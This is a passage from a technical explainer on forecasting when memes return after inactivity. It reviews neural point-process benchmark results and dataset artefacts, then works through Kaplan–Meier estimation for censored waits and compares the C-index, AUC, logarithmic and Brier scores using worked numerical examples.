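| Taobao browsing and purchases | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Stack Overflow badges | 1.011 | 1.014 | 1.033 |

On four of the five datasets, EPT-X's error is within about 2% of the median model's. It clearly improves on the median only for retweets, where its error is 11% lower but still four hours. The measure squares each error, which gives the longest gaps most of the weight, so the typical error may be much smaller.

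The Amazon result has a further problem because someone evidently resampled the times while preparing this widely used dataset. Dutta found that every gap lies between 0.010 and 0.015 or between 0.70 and 0.80, with the gaps spread evenly within each range. Dutta also scored models by the probability they gave to the actual times. On Amazon, this score mostly reflects how sharply a model reproduces the edges of the two ranges and how well it predicts which range comes next.

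We can also use the artefact to calculate the error of a constant forecast. About 31% of the test gaps are in the short range, so the average gap is about 0.52, and always predicting that average would give an error of 0.34. The best model's error of 0.324 is only about 5% lower. A forecaster who always knew which range came next would have an error of about 0.02.

*HoTPP Benchmark* (Karpukhin, Shipilov and Savchenko, 2024) tested a simple baseline that predicts the next event will come after the average gap between events. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is how far off the predictions were on average.

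| Data | Average gap | Best neural model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow badges | 0.602 | 0.639 | 6% worse |
| Financial transactions | 0.649 | 0.637 | 2% better |
| Retweets | 18.82 | 18.27 | 3% better |
| Amazon reviews | 0.304 | 0.245 | 19% better |
| Hospital records | 14.52 | 2.91 | 80% better |

Even the large lead on hospital records is mostly due to a poor baseline, because another simple method had an error of 3.23. The best constant to predict is also the median rather than the mean, because the median minimizes absolute error. If gaps followed an exponential distribution, predicting the median would give an error 6% lower than predicting the mean, which is a larger difference than the neural models' lead on retweets or transactions.

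*On the Predictive Accuracy of Neural Temporal Point Process Models* (Bosser and Ben Taieb, 2023) compared models on 15 real datasets, including tweets, retweets and Reddit comments, and found that a few recent events were often about as useful for prediction as the whole history. The predicted distributions of waiting times were generally well calibrated, so a model can give reliable probabilities even when it can't predict the exact time. The paper also concluded that several popular datasets may be unsuitable for comparing neural models.

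*Decomposable Transformer Point Processes* (Panos, 2024) went further and let the waiting time depend only on the type of the last event. This simple model predicted times better than five competing models on four datasets. But its error on Amazon reviews was 0.12, far below any in Dutta's table, so the two papers' results can't be ranked together.

Pretraining hasn't clearly solved the problem of predicting timing either. *In-Context Learning of Temporal Point Processes with Foundation Inference Models* (Berghaus, Seifner and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 14.4 million artificial events and applied it to real data. Its error for the next event on Taobao was 0.13, against 0.52 or 0.53 for five earlier models. However, the code for the earlier results predicted only the last event in each sequence, and most of the older models in Dutta's table score 0.126 on Taobao. Further training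 on the real data raised the new model's error from 0.13 to 0.16 on Taobao and from 0.34 to 0.45 on taxi trips.

In all these tests, the models predict the next event in a sequence, which for an active cascade may be minutes or hours away. The tests don't show how well the same models would forecast a return after a month of inactivity.

### A forecast for every date

A timing forecast is more informative if it gives the probability that an item will have returned by each date, rather than a single predicted date, because the probabilities show how uncertain the forecaster is. They form a curve that starts at zero and never falls. For the clock-change meme, the curve would stay low through the summer and rise steeply around 2 November. For most memes it would rise gradually, and it might level off well below 100% because some never return.

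To estimate a curve from past memes, a forecaster has to account for those that had not returned when observation ended. Their waits are censored, meaning we know only that they are longer than the time observed. Suppose ten memes have the following records, in days after the first burst.

- Five returned, on days 6, 10, 14, 30 and 60.
- Five had not returned when their records ended, on days 12, 20, 45, 90 and 90.

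The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method, counts each meme for as long as it was observed. For each day when a meme returns, the forecaster divides the number of returns by the number of memes that were still under observation and had not yet returned. Subtracting this fraction from one gives the chance of not returning that day. Multiplying these chances through a given day gives the chance that a meme has not returned by the end of that day.

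| Day | Still waiting and observed | Chance of returning that day | Chance of still waiting afterwards | Chance of having returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1/10 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 1/9 | 80% | 20% |
| 14 | 7 | 1/7 | 69% | 31% |
| 30 | 5 | 1/5 | 55% | 45% |
| 60 | 3 | 1/3 | 37% | 63% |

Only seven memes remain on day 14 because two had already returned and a third meme's record ended on day 12. The third meme still counts as evidence that returns don't always come within 12 days.

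Leaving out the five censored memes would raise the estimated share returning by day 30 from 45% to 80%. Treating them as memes that never return would lower the 60-day estimate from 63% to 50%. The curve also gives an updated forecast for a meme that has not returned by day 30. Its chance of returning by day 60 is 1 − 0.37/0.55, or about one third.

The method assumes that memes whose records ended early have the same prospects as those still under observation. This assumption could fail if data collection stops on 31 December, because many memes with short records would be Christmas pictures, which are unlikely to return in January. A forecaster could estimate separate curves for seasonal and other memes, or use a model that adjusts the curve for each meme's first burst.

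### Scoring a date or an order

If a forecaster has to name one day, the simplest score is absolute error. Its expected value is lowest at the median, the day by which the item has a 50% chance of having returned. In the example, the curve passes 50% on day 60. But if we score only the five memes that returned, the best single forecast is day 14, by which only 31% of memes are expected to have returned. Censored memes are hard to include because their error can't always be calculated. For the one last observed on day 45, a forecast of day 30 was wrong by at least 15 days, but the error of a forecast of day 60 is unknown.

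The concordance index, or C-index, scores how well a forecaster predicts the order of the returns. *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026) describes the original version as the share of comparable pairs that the forecaster orders correctly, with 0.5 for random ordering. A pair is comparable if we know which item returned first. The meme that returned on day 14 can be compared with the one last observed on day 20, but not with the one last observed on day 12. Of the 45 pairs among the ten memes, 29 are comparable.

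The C-index counts items that haven't returned as later than those that have, so it combines whether an item will return and when into one score. In the invented example with slow and fast items, the AUC is 0.89 for whether they return and 0.58 for timing, while the C-index is 0.76. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence of good timing forecasts.

Like AUC, the C-index can't measure calibration. *The C-index illusion* (2026) recommends adding a D-calibration test, which checks that actual returns are spread evenly over the predicted distributions. For example, about a tenth of returns should come before the item's predicted chance of having returned reaches 10%. The C-index is still by far the most widely reported score for waiting times, and Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers heavily overuse it.

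AUC at a fixed date suits a forecaster who has a deadline. To score forecasts of a return within 30 days, we label memes that came back by day 30 as positive and those known not to have returned by then as negative. The ten memes include four of each. The other two were last observed on days 12 and 20, so their labels are unknown, and we have to leave them out or give more weight to similar memes with complete records. This AUC measures how well forecasts separate returns by day 30 from later returns and non-returns, but not how well they distinguish a return on day 2 from one on day 29. The C-index is a poor substitute here because, as *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) points out, the true probabilities for a fixed date aren't guaranteed to get the best expected score.

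### What a median split discards

The Facebook timing task split the waits at their median, so its AUC did not measure how well a forecast ordered the returns within each half. Suppose six memes return after 2, 5, 13, 15, 60 and 300 days, and two forecasters rank them from earliest to latest.

| Forecaster | Predicted order (actual waits in days) | AUC for the median split | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
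| First | 2, 5, 13, 15, 60, 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 13, 5, 2, 300, 60, 15 | 1 | 0.6 |

Both forecasters put the three short waits before the three long ones, so both get a perfect AUC. But the second orders the memes wrongly within each half, predicting that the one that returned after 300 days would come back before the one that returned after 15. After the split, AUC compares only the nine pairs with one meme from each half and leaves out the other six. With 1,000 memes, AUC would leave out almost exactly half of all pairs.

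### Scoring the whole curve

Scoring every part of the curve requires a proper score, which gives forecasters their best expected result when they state the probabilities they actually believe. The logarithmic score, where lower is better, is a common choice. If an item returns, the forecast's score is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the period in which the item returned. If the record ends first, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to no return by then.

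Suppose two forecasters divide their probability for one meme as follows.

| Period | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 14 | 30% | 70% |
| Days 15 to 30 | 15% | 10% |
| Days 31 to 60 | 20% | 10% |
| Later or never | 35% | 10% |

Their scores depend on what happens.

| Outcome | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on day 9 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Returns on day 40 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
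| Has not returned by day 30, when the record ends | 0.60 | 1.61 |

B does better if the meme returns quickly but is penalized for overconfidence otherwise. If A's probabilities are correct and we eventually learn which period each meme belongs to, A will average 1.34 over many similar memes and B will average 1.72. The score includes the censored meme without requiring a guess about when it returned.

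The Brier score can also cover the whole curve if we calculate it at each date and average the results. A gave a 45% chance of a return by day 30 and B gave 80%. The return came on day 40, so their Brier scores at day 30 are 0.20 and 0.64. Researchers usually handle censoring by giving extra weight to items that remain under observation, so that these items also represent similar ones whose records ended early.

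These adjustments don't always keep the score proper. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which an inaccurate distribution gets a better Brier score than the true one, and attributes this to the difficulty of estimating the weights. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that a version of the logarithmic score for censored data is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities get the best expected score. However, *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) shows that standard versions of both scores can fail when observation ends too soon or some items never have the event. For the Brier score, the error favours forecasts that overstate the chance of a return, especially at late dates. This is a serious problem for memes because many never return.

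A platform can avoid most of this difficulty by testing only on memes it has followed for the same length of time, such as 180 days, and treating "no return within 180 days" as one of the possible outcomes. Every outcome is then known, so the ordinary logarithmic and Brier scores are proper without any weighting. But even the newest memes in the test will be six months old. As a baseline, the platform should also score a single curve estimated from earlier memes and applied to every new one. A model that can't beat this curve is no use for predicting when a particular meme will return.
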